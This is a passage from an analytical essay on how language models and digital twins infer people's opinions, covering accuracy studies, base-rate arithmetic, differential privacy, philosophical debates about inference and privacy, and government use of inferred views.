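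Opus 5.5 still got 67.1 per cent of answers right when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, so a much shorter conversation may reveal nearly as much. With the full record it got 72.8 per cent right, about the same as the 72.6 per cent for a conventional classifier trained on other people's answers to the same question. A detailed enough record of one person can apparently make up for not having other people's answers to the question, although Opus 5.5 was probably trained on published results from this survey.

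Several of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations. The study's design and data collection came first.

### Close to the right answer, but for everyone

A second set of twins shows how much the choice of score can raise a model's apparent accuracy. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's answers to those 88 questions, mostly reasoning puzzles and purchase decisions, from their answers to the rest. Its accuracy was 71.7 per cent. The participants' own retest consistency was 81.7 per cent, so the model's accuracy was 88 per cent of that figure.

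This scoring gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Random answers therefore score 59.2 per cent on average, which is 72 per cent of retest consistency.

The same people later took part in 19 new studies, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used as a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a given news article or apply for a given job. Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to each question. Unlike accuracy, the correlation shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

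| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Using hundreds of answers about a person's personality, reasoning and finances improved accuracy by 0.2 points compared with using 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.20, which is weak. At that level, the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. The correlation was even lower on political questions.

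Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how a person's record can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and is off by one each time. A model given their full records predicts 3 and 5, which is still off by one each time but puts the two people in the right order.

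These correlations are much weaker than those Park and colleagues found. On survey questions with ordered answers, their best twins had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants, whose own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. (They used a type of correlation designed for ordered categories, which tends to be higher than the ordinary one.) The difference probably has more to do with how relevant the records were than with which models were used. Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got above 0.23. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and the participants' interviews and other answers covered the same subjects. A personality test has much less bearing on whether someone will share a news article, so the size of a record may matter less than whether it contains something relevant.

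### More data and better-organised data

Companies and research institutes often hold large records collected for purposes other than building twins. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested how well twins can be built from such data, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They gave three open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had the models predict 183 other answers. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. One of the models was 65 to 66 per cent accurate when given no personal data.

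The extra data helped most on questions where the obvious answer was wrong. The researchers sorted the questions by how accurately the model answered them without personal data. Going from basic demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest third. An average over all questions therefore understates what a record reveals about people who differ from the majority.

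But these results provide little evidence about opinions, because only seven of the 183 predicted questions (3.8 per cent) concern attitudes, values or personality. Most of the rest are about work, income, housing, family and migration, where one fact often determines another.

Organising a person's survey answers better makes predictions slightly more accurate. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model rewrite the Twin-2K-500 answers of 100 people as profiles with separate parts for background, decision-making and preferences. Digital twins given these profiles were 1.2 to 1.3 points more accurate than twins given the raw answers, mainly because they predicted purchases better. Letting the model speculate more freely when it wrote the profiles made no clear difference.

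Giving a model a few well-chosen answers can help more than giving it a person's whole record. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), a small OpenAI model predicted whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products. It was right about 57 per cent of the time when it had a person's whole record, and about 62 per cent when it had only seven answers, about spending habits and taste for unusual brands, and a rule for using them. The researchers had found the seven questions and the rule by studying 20 other people's decisions about 20 other products. Still, 62 per cent is much closer to a coin toss than to these people's own consistency of 85 per cent.

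### Right about the population, wrong about the person

A model can be right about a population and know nothing about its members. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support same-sex marriage, and a program picks 60 names at random and labels them supporters. Its estimate for the group is exactly right. For individuals, it is right with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, also point out that shuffling digital twins' answers among people would leave every average unchanged. They examined 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins and added one on how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. The twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average.

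Conversely, a model may put people in the right order but place them all too far to the left. Real answers from a small sample can correct that kind of error, as in Wei and Zhu's method for surveys, but they can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack.

An error in the average guarantees errors about individuals. In the Twin-2K-500 study, about 45 per cent of the people supported increasing deportations, but 74 per cent of all the twins opposed it. Even if everyone in the other 55 per cent had a twin that opposed it, at least 19 per cent of the people supported it and had a twin that opposed it. That is more than four in ten of the supporters. Park and colleagues found almost no average lean to the left or right with Opus 5.5, so newer models may have largely overcome this fault.

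### Looking for a rare opinion

Privacy worries often concern unpopular opinions, which are the hardest to identify reliably. Suppose 2 per cent of a population approve of political violence, and someone uses a model to find them. We can roughly estimate how well this would work from the AUC of Kim and Lee's model, which was 0.701 on questions nobody had answered and 0.862 on questions people had answered in other years.

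The model gives each person a score. Assume that the scores of people who hold the opinion and people who don't follow two bell curves of equal width, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the holders' average is higher by d. The difference between a random holder's score and a random non-holder's has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

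AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Solving for d gives 0.75 when the AUC is 0.701 and 1.54 when it is 0.862.

Next, the user has to choose a score above which the model flags people. If the user accepts wrongly flagging 1 per cent of non-holders, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the non-holders' average. The share of holders above it is Φ(d − 2.33), which gives

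Φ(0.75 − 2.33) = 0.06 and Φ(1.54 − 2.33) = 0.22.

In a population of 10,000, there are 200 holders and 9,800 non-holders, of whom the model flags 98.

| | AUC 0.701 | AUC 0.862 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders flagged | 11 | 43 |
| Holders missed | 189 | 157 |
| Non-holders wrongly flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Share of flagged people who hold the opinion | 10% | 31% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. Even with the better model, more than two-thirds of the people flagged don't approve of political violence. Non-holders outnumber holders 49 to 1, so the 1 per cent of non-holders who are flagged outnumber the 22 per cent of holders who are. The better model's overall accuracy is 97.5 per cent, slightly below the 98 per cent that a program would achieve by flagging nobody.

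The results look better when an opinion divides the population evenly. The best cut-off is then halfway between the two averages, and the accuracy is Φ(d/2), which is 65 per cent for an AUC of 0.701 and 78 per cent for an AUC of 0.862.

These calculations probably overstate the models' accuracy, because pooling many questions inflates both AUCs. The results for rare opinions also depend heavily on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the curves.

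### Acting only on confident predictions

Someone who wants to avoid mistakes can choose to act only on the people whose scores are furthest from the cut-off, as with the widest distances in the Debate.org belief space. Under the same assumptions, this steeply raises the accuracy for an evenly split opinion.

| Predictions used | AUC 0.701 | AUC 0.862 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% |
| The most confident half | 73% | 90% |
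| The most confident tenth | 83% | 98% |

With the better model, the tenth of people with the most confident predictions are nearly as exposed as if they had stated their opinion, while those in the middle face little risk.

Being selective helps less with a rare opinion. If the user allows only one non-holder in a thousand to be wrongly flagged, the better model flags 12 holders and 10 non-holders in the population of 10,000. More than half of the people it flags hold the opinion, but it misses 94 per cent of holders. The weaker model flags two holders and 10 non-holders.

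All this requires confidence scores that show how likely an answer is to be right. GPT-4o's ratings of its own confidence were informative when it guessed people's political party from their posts, but a rating of 5 is not a probability. Park and colleagues asked for probabilities when they tested Opus 5.5 on 200 participants. Its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70 per cent likely were right about 70 per cent of the time.

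Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction informative, though. If 70 per cent of people agree with a statement, a program that outputs "70 per cent" for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Park and colleagues also calculated how much the model's probabilities reduced the average squared error, compared with using each question's overall results as the prediction. The reduction was 3 per cent with demographics alone, 21 per cent with the interview, and 28 per cent with the interview and survey answers together. The twins given only demographics were well calibrated too, but their predictions provided hardly any information about individuals.

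Ignoring a model's uncertain predictions still leaves mistakes, especially about people who disagree with others who resemble them. The model is most confident about people whose records look typical of one side, so it may confidently predict that a churchgoing Republican who opposes abortion also opposes same-sex marriage, even if he supports it.

### When errors fall unevenly

A model can also be less reliable for some groups than for others, as the survey results on education, income and race showed. Richer records seem to narrow some of these gaps. With only demographics, Opus 5.5's accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst, and by 6.9 points between levels of education. With the interview and survey answers, those gaps fell to 5.2 and 2.7 points. People's consistency when retested also differed, by 5.2 points across political groups and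 3.5 points across levels of education, so much of the remaining gaps may reflect some groups giving less steady answers. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with the richer records.

A model can be almost equally accurate for two groups even though its flags are much less reliable in one of them. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of people hold an opinion and the model finds 22 per cent of them. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-holders in one group but 3 per cent in another, perhaps because the second group's religious vocabulary resembles that of extremists. Its accuracy differs by only about two points between the groups. But among 10,000 people in the second group, it flags 294 non-holders along with the 43 holders, so a flagged person has a 13 per cent chance of holding the opinion, compared with 31 per cent in the first group. Someone who treats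 all flags alike will wrong members of the second group three times as often.

Hardly any of the studies so far report errors this way. Accuracy by group doesn't show whether a model misses people's unpopular opinions or attributes them to people who don't hold them, and only the second kind of error puts an innocent person under suspicion.

### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a campaign wants to reach the 2 per cent who hold a harmless minority view, such as support for a small party. If it writes to the 141 people flagged by the better model, it reaches 43 supporters, compared with about three if it chose 141 people at random. The other 98 letters cost it some postage. Even with the weaker model, each letter is about five times as likely to reach a supporter as one sent at random. Targeting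 can therefore be worthwhile even when most of the predictions are wrong, so a low positive predictive value won't stop anyone from using them.

An employer, landlord or police force that judged people by the same flags would be wrong about 98 of the 141 people flagged. Someone who loses a job over an opinion she doesn't hold isn't helped by the 43 correct guesses. Using only the most confident predictions reduces the number of people misjudged, but even in the best case in the table above, with an evenly split opinion and the stronger model, about 2 in every 100 judgments would be wrong. None of the twins tested on real opinions has come close to that level on average.

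People also sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, a difficulty that better models won't remove. Park and colleagues' participants changed about 22 per cent of their answers on political attitudes and voting within two weeks. Even a perfect record of what someone said two weeks ago would be shaky evidence of what she thinks today.

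## Whether a correct guess violates privacy

In a town where most people support same-sex marriage, a program that outputs "support" for everyone is right about most of them, but it would be odd to say the program violated their privacy. So a violation must require more than a correct guess, and people disagree about what else it requires.

Many computer scientists who work on privacy think a guess violates someone's privacy only if it reveals something learned from that person's own data. Their critics think it also matters who makes the guess and what they want it for.

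### The smoking argument

The computer scientists' view comes from research on differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of an analysis would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but it would have done so even if she had not taken part in the study. It also helps her, because she joins a programme to give up smoking. Dwork wants a privacy guarantee to protect Mary only from harm that comes from taking part.

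Applied to opinions, the argument runs:

1. A guess violates a person's privacy only if it reveals something learned from her own data.
2. A guess based on population patterns would be the same if she had never taken part.
3. So a guess based on population patterns doesn't violate her privacy.

Arithmetic supports the claim that the guess would be the same without the person's own answer. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 churchgoing Republicans, and 8,000 of them oppose same-sex marriage. Removing one woman who opposes it lowers the share of opponents from 80 per cent to 79.998 per cent. Anyone who knows her church and party will still guess, correctly, that she opposes it.

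The best reason to accept that a violation requires her own data is that the obvious alternative is too broad. Under that alternative, a study violates her privacy if people know more about her after its release than before. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that this would make every finding a violation, including the finding that smoking causes cancer. Cryptographers can demand that an eavesdropper learn nothing from a coded message, because the eavesdropper and the intended reader are different people. But Dwork notes that the analyst a published study is meant to inform may also be the person who misuses it.

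In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) used the argument in a public dispute over the US census. The Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 results with differential privacy. Critics tested the plan by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Predictions made with the protected data were as accurate as those made with the 2010 data, and the critics concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

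These predictions combine statistics about surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Hispanic, which makes the odds 60 to 40. If Hispanic people are only a quarter as likely as others to live in the voter's neighbourhood, the odds fall to 15 to 40, or a 27 per cent chance that she is Hispanic. Bun and the nine other signatories replied that census data are supposed to make such predictions possible, and that calling them violations would "define science to be a privacy attack". *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* likewise uses the term "simple inference non-attack" for an even simpler method, which assigns every resident the majority race of her census block.

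Bun and colleagues also say that such a prediction is not about the individual, because it would change if she moved house. This is less convincing, since a diagnosis would also change if the test results changed, and it is still about the patient. Their main argument doesn't depend on this claim.

A more serious limitation is that the argument defends only the people who publish a pattern. In the letter's example, "we are told" that a Mr S smokes, and we infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The letter doesn't address who told us, or whether an employer may look up what his smoking implies.

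### What differential privacy promises

The formal definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they contain one particular person's record. An analysis K, which includes some deliberate randomness, is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) is in S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the promise is. Suppose an insurer consults the results before deciding whether to cover a woman, and would have a 10 per cent chance of refusing if her record were not in the data. Including her record can multiply that chance by at most exp(ε). With ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so the chance could rise to about 11 per cent. With ε = 1, it could rise to about 27 per cent. Ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each can together raise the chance as much as one with an ε of 1. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

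Differential privacy matters most when a group is small. If eight people in a group of ten oppose same-sex marriage, someone who knows that total and the views of nine members can work out the tenth member's view. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the total. It does not stop anyone from learning that churchgoing Republicans mostly oppose same-sex marriage and inferring that a particular churchgoing Republican probably does too. It also covers only a person's own record. If a woman's brother has a record that includes how the whole family votes, removing her record leaves that information in his.

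### Three sources of a guess

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a survey respondent opposes same-sex marriage. The information could have come from three places.

| Source | Example | Would removing her record from the training data help? | Does differentially private training limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population patterns | Most people with her religion and party oppose it | No | No |
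| Her other disclosures | She has told a chatbot about her church | No, if the guesser already has them | No |
| Her record in the training data | The model has stored her answer | Yes | Yes |

The smoking argument is strongest for population patterns, but an insurer can infer little about a particular person from a pattern alone. To apply the pattern to Mary, the insurer has to know that she smokes. Nearly all the predictions in the earlier sections likewise combine a pattern with something the person disclosed.

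Kim and Lee's survey model learns patterns from tens of thousands of people, and these would hardly change if the respondent had never taken part. But the model also needs her answers to other questions to make a prediction tailored to her, so it is wrong to say that the guess would be the same without her participation. The same applies to digital twins and to guesses from someone's ChatGPT history.

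### Whether a model leaks the pattern or the record

It's hard to tell from a correct prediction alone whether a trained model has revealed a general pattern or a particular person's record. Jayaraman and Evans designed their experiments to separate the two. They trained a small neural network on the records of 50,000 Texas hospital patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures each had undergone. An attacker who knew everything in each patient's record except ethnicity then tried to find Hispanic patients among 10,000 of the 50,000.

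Each attacker also has some complete records of other patients. The first uses them for imputation, without consulting the hospital's model. The second adds the model's outputs. The third also looks inside the network, finds the ten neurons (units whose values the network computes for each patient) that respond most strongly to Hispanic patients, and combines their values with the imputation. The table gives the share of each method's top 100 picks who were Hispanic. Picking at random would give 28 per cent.

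| Method | 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| The same, with differentially private training | 62% | 57% | 52% |

With 5,000 records, the differences between the methods are within the margin of error, so the model gives a real advantage only to an attacker who has fewer records.

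Three further tests suggest that this advantage did not come from the model leaking the patients' own records. In the first, Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients whom imputation had marked as non-Hispanic and the neurons had marked as Hispanic. There were about 76 in an average run, and about 39 of them really were Hispanic. The researchers removed those 39 from the training data and trained the model again. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed for the first time. Removing their records may have protected the other 16, but the 11 new exposures show that retraining changes the list anyway. Retraining once with nothing removed would have made this clearer.

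In the second test, they trained the model with differential privacy, at an ε of 1. This made no real difference to the attack (bottom row of the table), but it cut the model's accuracy at its intended task from 46 to 30 per cent. In the third, they compared patients inside and outside this private model's training data. Using the neurons alone, about 49 per cent of the attack's picks were correct for patients in the training data and 48 per cent for those outside it. The model revealed how ethnicity relates to the rest of a hospital record, which exposed patients about equally whether or not their own records had been used in training.

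Defenders of the smoking argument could cite these results, since the model seems to have leaked only "science". Jayaraman and Evans accept that defence only when the pattern is already public. If it isn't, releasing the model reveals the pattern to outsiders, who can then guess more accurately about individuals. They add that a person harmed by a guess has no reason to care whether it came from a leaked record or a leaked pattern. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because withholding your record can prevent that record from leaking but does nothing about a leaked pattern.

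The target here was ethnicity, but the same reasoning applies to opinions. Public surveys already show how religion and party relate to views on same-sex marriage, so a model that reveals this adds little. But there may be no public survey of what one company's staff think about joining a union. A model trained on their private messages could reveal the pattern of their views to outsiders, and applying differential privacy to each employee's record would not prevent this.

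### The case for the guesser

The smoking argument leaves open whether it is wrong to infer an opinion from what a person has disclosed. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that such an inference doesn't violate the person's right to privacy. His "Inference Principle" holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating that right.

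In Mainz's main example, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones does vote Republican, doesn't want Tim to know, and had no idea that his truck could reveal this. Mainz sees no violation, because Jones chose to talk about the truck, Tim obtained the public data properly, and it is hard to see how combining the two could be wrong. He also follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1975 that we can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not just by knowing something about him.

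Mainz's main opponents are the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think people give up privacy only over information they mean to disclose. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. A geneticist uses it to work out that she has a rare disorder she has kept secret, and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say the geneticist violates her privacy, since she never meant to publish the diagnosis. They accept that even Sherlock Holmes would infringe her privacy if he deduced the disorder from her stories at a party, knowing she wanted to hide it.

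Mainz thinks this asks too much. If Tim knew that he couldn't help drawing conclusions from people's cars, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. This is a good reply about thoughts, because we often can't help having them. It is much weaker when applied to Tim's model, because he had to build it and then run it on Jones, and he could easily comply with a duty not to do that. Mainz treats the model as an easier case than Holmes because the inference doesn't take place in anyone's mind, but for the same reason, his best objection to policing inferences doesn't apply to it.

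The argument that an inference is legitimate because each step in making it is legitimate has two problems. First, it assumes that drawing the inference is a legitimate step, which is what the two sides dispute. Second, steps that are harmless one at a time can add up to something objectionable. Anyone may notice a neighbour leaving her house, but it is objectionable to write down every departure for a year.

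Mainz concedes in a footnote that Tom may have obtained information by deception if he got Smith to disclose it, knowing that Smith was unaware of what Tom could infer from it and would object. The principle then gives Tom no protection. This exception would probably apply to a company that ran a quiz about films to learn people's politics without telling them, and to the prying chatbot that Staab and colleagues simulated.

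Mainz mentions a rival argument but doesn't fully answer it. Someone who X-rays a closed case to see its contents violates the owner's privacy, and it isn't obvious why a statistical method that reveals the same contents should be different. The comparison is weak for most opinion predictions, which are far less reliable than an X-ray. It is more persuasive for the small share of people whose opinions a model predicts with high confidence and nearly always correctly.

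### Settings, reasons and other people's disclosures

Under contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a violation depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not on whose data someone used. To judge a flow, we ask whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A woman who tells her priest in confession that she doubts church teaching expects him to keep her doubts to himself. If her employer learned of them, the flow would break the norms of confession even if the information were accurate.

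An inference can change several of these features at once. Tim ended up with information about Jones's vote after Jones gave him information about a truck. If Tim were Jones's manager, he would have information that many people think managers shouldn't seek, and it would make little difference to Jones whether it came from a model or an opened letter. The smoking argument is based only on where a guess came from, and the theory's strongest point against it is that where the guess ends up also matters. The theory's weakness is that it depends on settled norms, and few exist yet for what a chatbot company may infer. A defender of Mainz could also object that no information about Jones's vote flowed from Jones to Tim.

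In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply when someone draws an invasive or damaging conclusion about a person that is hard to verify, and uses it to make an important decision. Whoever draws the conclusion should be able to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the decision, and that the method is reliable. The person it concerns should be able to challenge it. Wachter and Mittelstadt meant this as a reform of data protection law, but it is also a plausible moral claim about what we owe people when we judge them on a guess.

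Many opinion predictions would fail the test of reliability. In the earlier calculation about a rare opinion, fewer than a third of the people flagged by the better model held it. But a perfectly reliable prediction could still fail for lack of relevance, since a landlord has no good reason to consider a tenant's views on same-sex marriage. It is less clear that this is a right to privacy. Refusing someone a flat because of a bad inference is unjust, but we might equally call it unfair treatment. *Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) argues that a privacy violation is itself a state of mind, such as knowing something about a person, and that it is wrong because it rests on an illicit reason, much as discrimination does. This contradicts Thomson's view that simply knowing something can't violate anyone's privacy.

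Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum raised a different problem in 2014. If enough people, even a minority, disclose both an opinion and the everyday facts that go with it, anyone can infer the opinion of others who disclose only the facts. They called this the "tyranny of the minority". Jayaraman and Evans' results show how small that minority can be. Imputation from 5,000 known records, about one in 185 of the patients in the full data set, matched the attacks that used the model.

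Under differential privacy, Mary can join a study safely because joining makes almost no difference to what others can infer about her. For the same reason, staying out gives her almost no protection. Asking each person for consent to use her data doesn't solve this problem, because the data that expose Mary come from other people.

Mainz discusses a similar case, in which Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from what her friends have posted. He argues that we all draw such conclusions about our friends' friends, and that nobody calls it a violation. He allows that Facebook may still do wrong in how it uses the inference or how it found out who her friends are. The comparison is fair for a single guess, but his claim that the number of people affected makes no difference in principle seems less convincing. A person can still keep her politics from most of the people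 she deals with when only a few acquaintances guess, but not when a company guesses everyone's politics and sells the results.

Kim and Lee also say that predicting someone's opinion without consent could infringe her autonomy even if the prediction is accurate, and that democracy depends on people forming their opinions for themselves. They don't develop this point, but one argument for it is that a person normally chooses when to state an opinion, to whom and in what words, and a prediction takes some of that choice away. But a prediction that nobody sees or acts on leaves her as free as before, so the objection applies mainly to predictions that reach her or influence how others treat her.

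### Which inferences ChatGPT users accept

If the answer depends on norms, it helps to know what people accept. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their software first extracted facts from a person's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. For example, if someone asks for help with a sick note and says she can still finish some work that night, the software might infer that she feels under pressure at work.

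The software sorted its inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the software added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. This gave 215 inferences, 12 for each person except one, who had 11. Participants rated each inference on scales from 1 to 5 and then discussed them in an interview.

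The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort rating was 4.0, but 14 of them rated at least one inference 1 or 2. They were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising.

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
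| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable more often than accurate ones. Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, and 15 of those (9 per cent) made them uncomfortable. They rated about 34 as inaccurate, and 22 of those (roughly two-thirds) made them uncomfortable. Some accurate inferences still seemed out of place. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants also objected when the software treated material for a task as a fact about them, such as when it inferred an interest in acting from brainstorming for a course. A student who asks for help arguing against same-sex marriage in a class debate could similarly object if the software inferred that they opposed it.

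The largest differences concerned who would use the inference.

| Who would use it, and for what | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

All three figures are ratings of the same inferences, drawn from the same messages, so they should be equal if people cared only about where a guess came from. The pattern fits contextual integrity much better, but the questions paired each recipient with a particular use, so we can't tell whether the recipient or the use mattered more. Comfort also varied by subject, averaging 4.17 for interests and 3.11 for relationships for use by the AI company.

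The study's eighteen participants mostly used ChatGPT every day and had agreed to have their histories analysed, so their reactions are not a reliable guide to the public's. None of the six categories was political opinion, and the inferences came from the researchers' software, which may not match what ChatGPT itself infers. People's comfort with a practice also doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable, since they may not foresee its consequences. Still, the study is evidence that users don't object to every inference about them, and that a guess can bother them even when it is based on information they chose to share.

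### Four hard cases

If Tim only wonders how Jones votes and happens to be right, he hasn't violated Jones's privacy under almost all of the positions. Neighbours have always guessed at each other's politics, so the guess breaks no norm, and Tim makes no decision he would have to justify. Only Rumbold and Wilson object, provided that Tim could have avoided the inference and knows Jones wants to keep his vote private. Their view seems too strict for a passing thought, but not if Tim runs his model on the whole street and sells the list to a campaign. His guess about Jones would be the same in both cases, so the second must be wrong because of the effort he put into finding out and what he did with the result.

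**A confident guess turns out to be wrong.** A model predicts that a churchgoing Republican opposes same-sex marriage, but he supports it. The model has revealed no secret, and Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate his privacy. The right to reasonable inferences handles this case best because it concerns whether the method was good enough for the decision. A privacy harm may still follow if his employer acts on the mistake, because he can correct it only by disclosing his real view, which he may have wanted to keep to himself.

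**She refused to answer.** A respondent answers fifty questions and declines the one about same-sex marriage, and a model predicts her answer from the other fifty. Kim and Lee worry about this case in particular. The smoking argument doesn't apply, because the prediction uses her own answers. She wasn't careless about what she disclosed either, since she was asked directly and said no. Survey statisticians have nevertheless filled in such answers for decades, and few people object when the result goes only into a national average. The terms of a survey interview plausibly allow that, but they don't allow anyone to attach the predicted answer to her name and act on it. Doing so would make her right to refuse worthless, and it is the clearest violation among the four cases.

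**She has no opinion yet.** If she has never thought about same-sex marriage, a prediction can't expose a view that she was hiding. It may still violate her privacy, because a forecast can be sensitive before it comes true. In the smoking example, Mr S doesn't have cancer yet, but he could reasonably object if his employer calculated his risk and passed it round the office. Unlike cancer, opinions can be changed by other people's arguments. If a campaign predicts that she will end up opposing same-sex marriage and sends her only material that pushes her that way, the prediction may help to make itself true. The objection from autonomy is then stronger than any objection from privacy, because the campaign has interfered with how she makes up her mind.

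## How inferred opinions are used and whom they harm

Governments, chatbot companies and political campaigns have reasons to act on guesses about people's opinions. Courts have documented some uses of these guesses and researchers have demonstrated others in experiments, but some are still only feared.

How an inferred opinion harms someone depends partly on whether she ever stated it. If she posts "I oppose same-sex marriage" and a program lists her as an opponent, the program has classified her statement. If it lists her as an opponent after reading about her church and her garden, it is predicting an opinion she never expressed. The classification may hurt her more because it's usually right, but she could have avoided it by not stating her opinion, which wouldn't have prevented the prediction.

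| Use | What it mostly acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments punishing noncitizens for their views | Stated opinions | Documented in court |
| Chatbots adapting to a user's politics | Stated and unstated opinions together | Demonstrated in a small study |
| Assistants giving away a user's private life to others | Hints in the assistant's messages | Demonstrated for health, religion and money, feared for politics |
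| Naming the authors of anonymous posts | Stated opinions | Demonstrated |
| Campaigns choosing whom to contact | Predicted opinions | Documented |
| Campaigns tailoring what they say | Predicted opinions | Tested, with mostly small gains |

### Government monitoring of noncitizens

In March 2025 the US State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to revoke the visas of students engaged in what it called "pro-Hamas" activity, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Two federal courts have since examined how officials chose their targets. The American Association of University Professors and other academic groups brought the first case, which went to a nine-day trial in Massachusetts. Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous student brought the second. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the first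 court's findings of fact in its *Memorandum of Decision* (2026).

According to the courts, investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts to review a list of about 5,000 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of them and sent the reports to senior officials. Officials justified the arrests that followed by citing attendance at protests, association with pro-Palestinian groups, social media posts and newspaper articles. They acknowledged that none of the reports on the arrested students relied on violence or material support for terrorist groups.

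The students had said or done these things in public, so no one had to predict them. But officials did infer opinions. The Massachusetts court found that they consistently treated campus protests about Palestine as "pro-Hamas" in themselves. A student who marched against the war in Gaza may never have supported Hamas, and attributing that view to her is the same kind of step a model takes when it infers a vote from a pickup truck. Nobody could check the inference, because the senior intelligence official whose office wrote the reports received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations".

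In September 2025 the Massachusetts court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by deliberately singling out pro-Palestinian and anti-Israel speech to deter it. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the government filed a brief on 29 October 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

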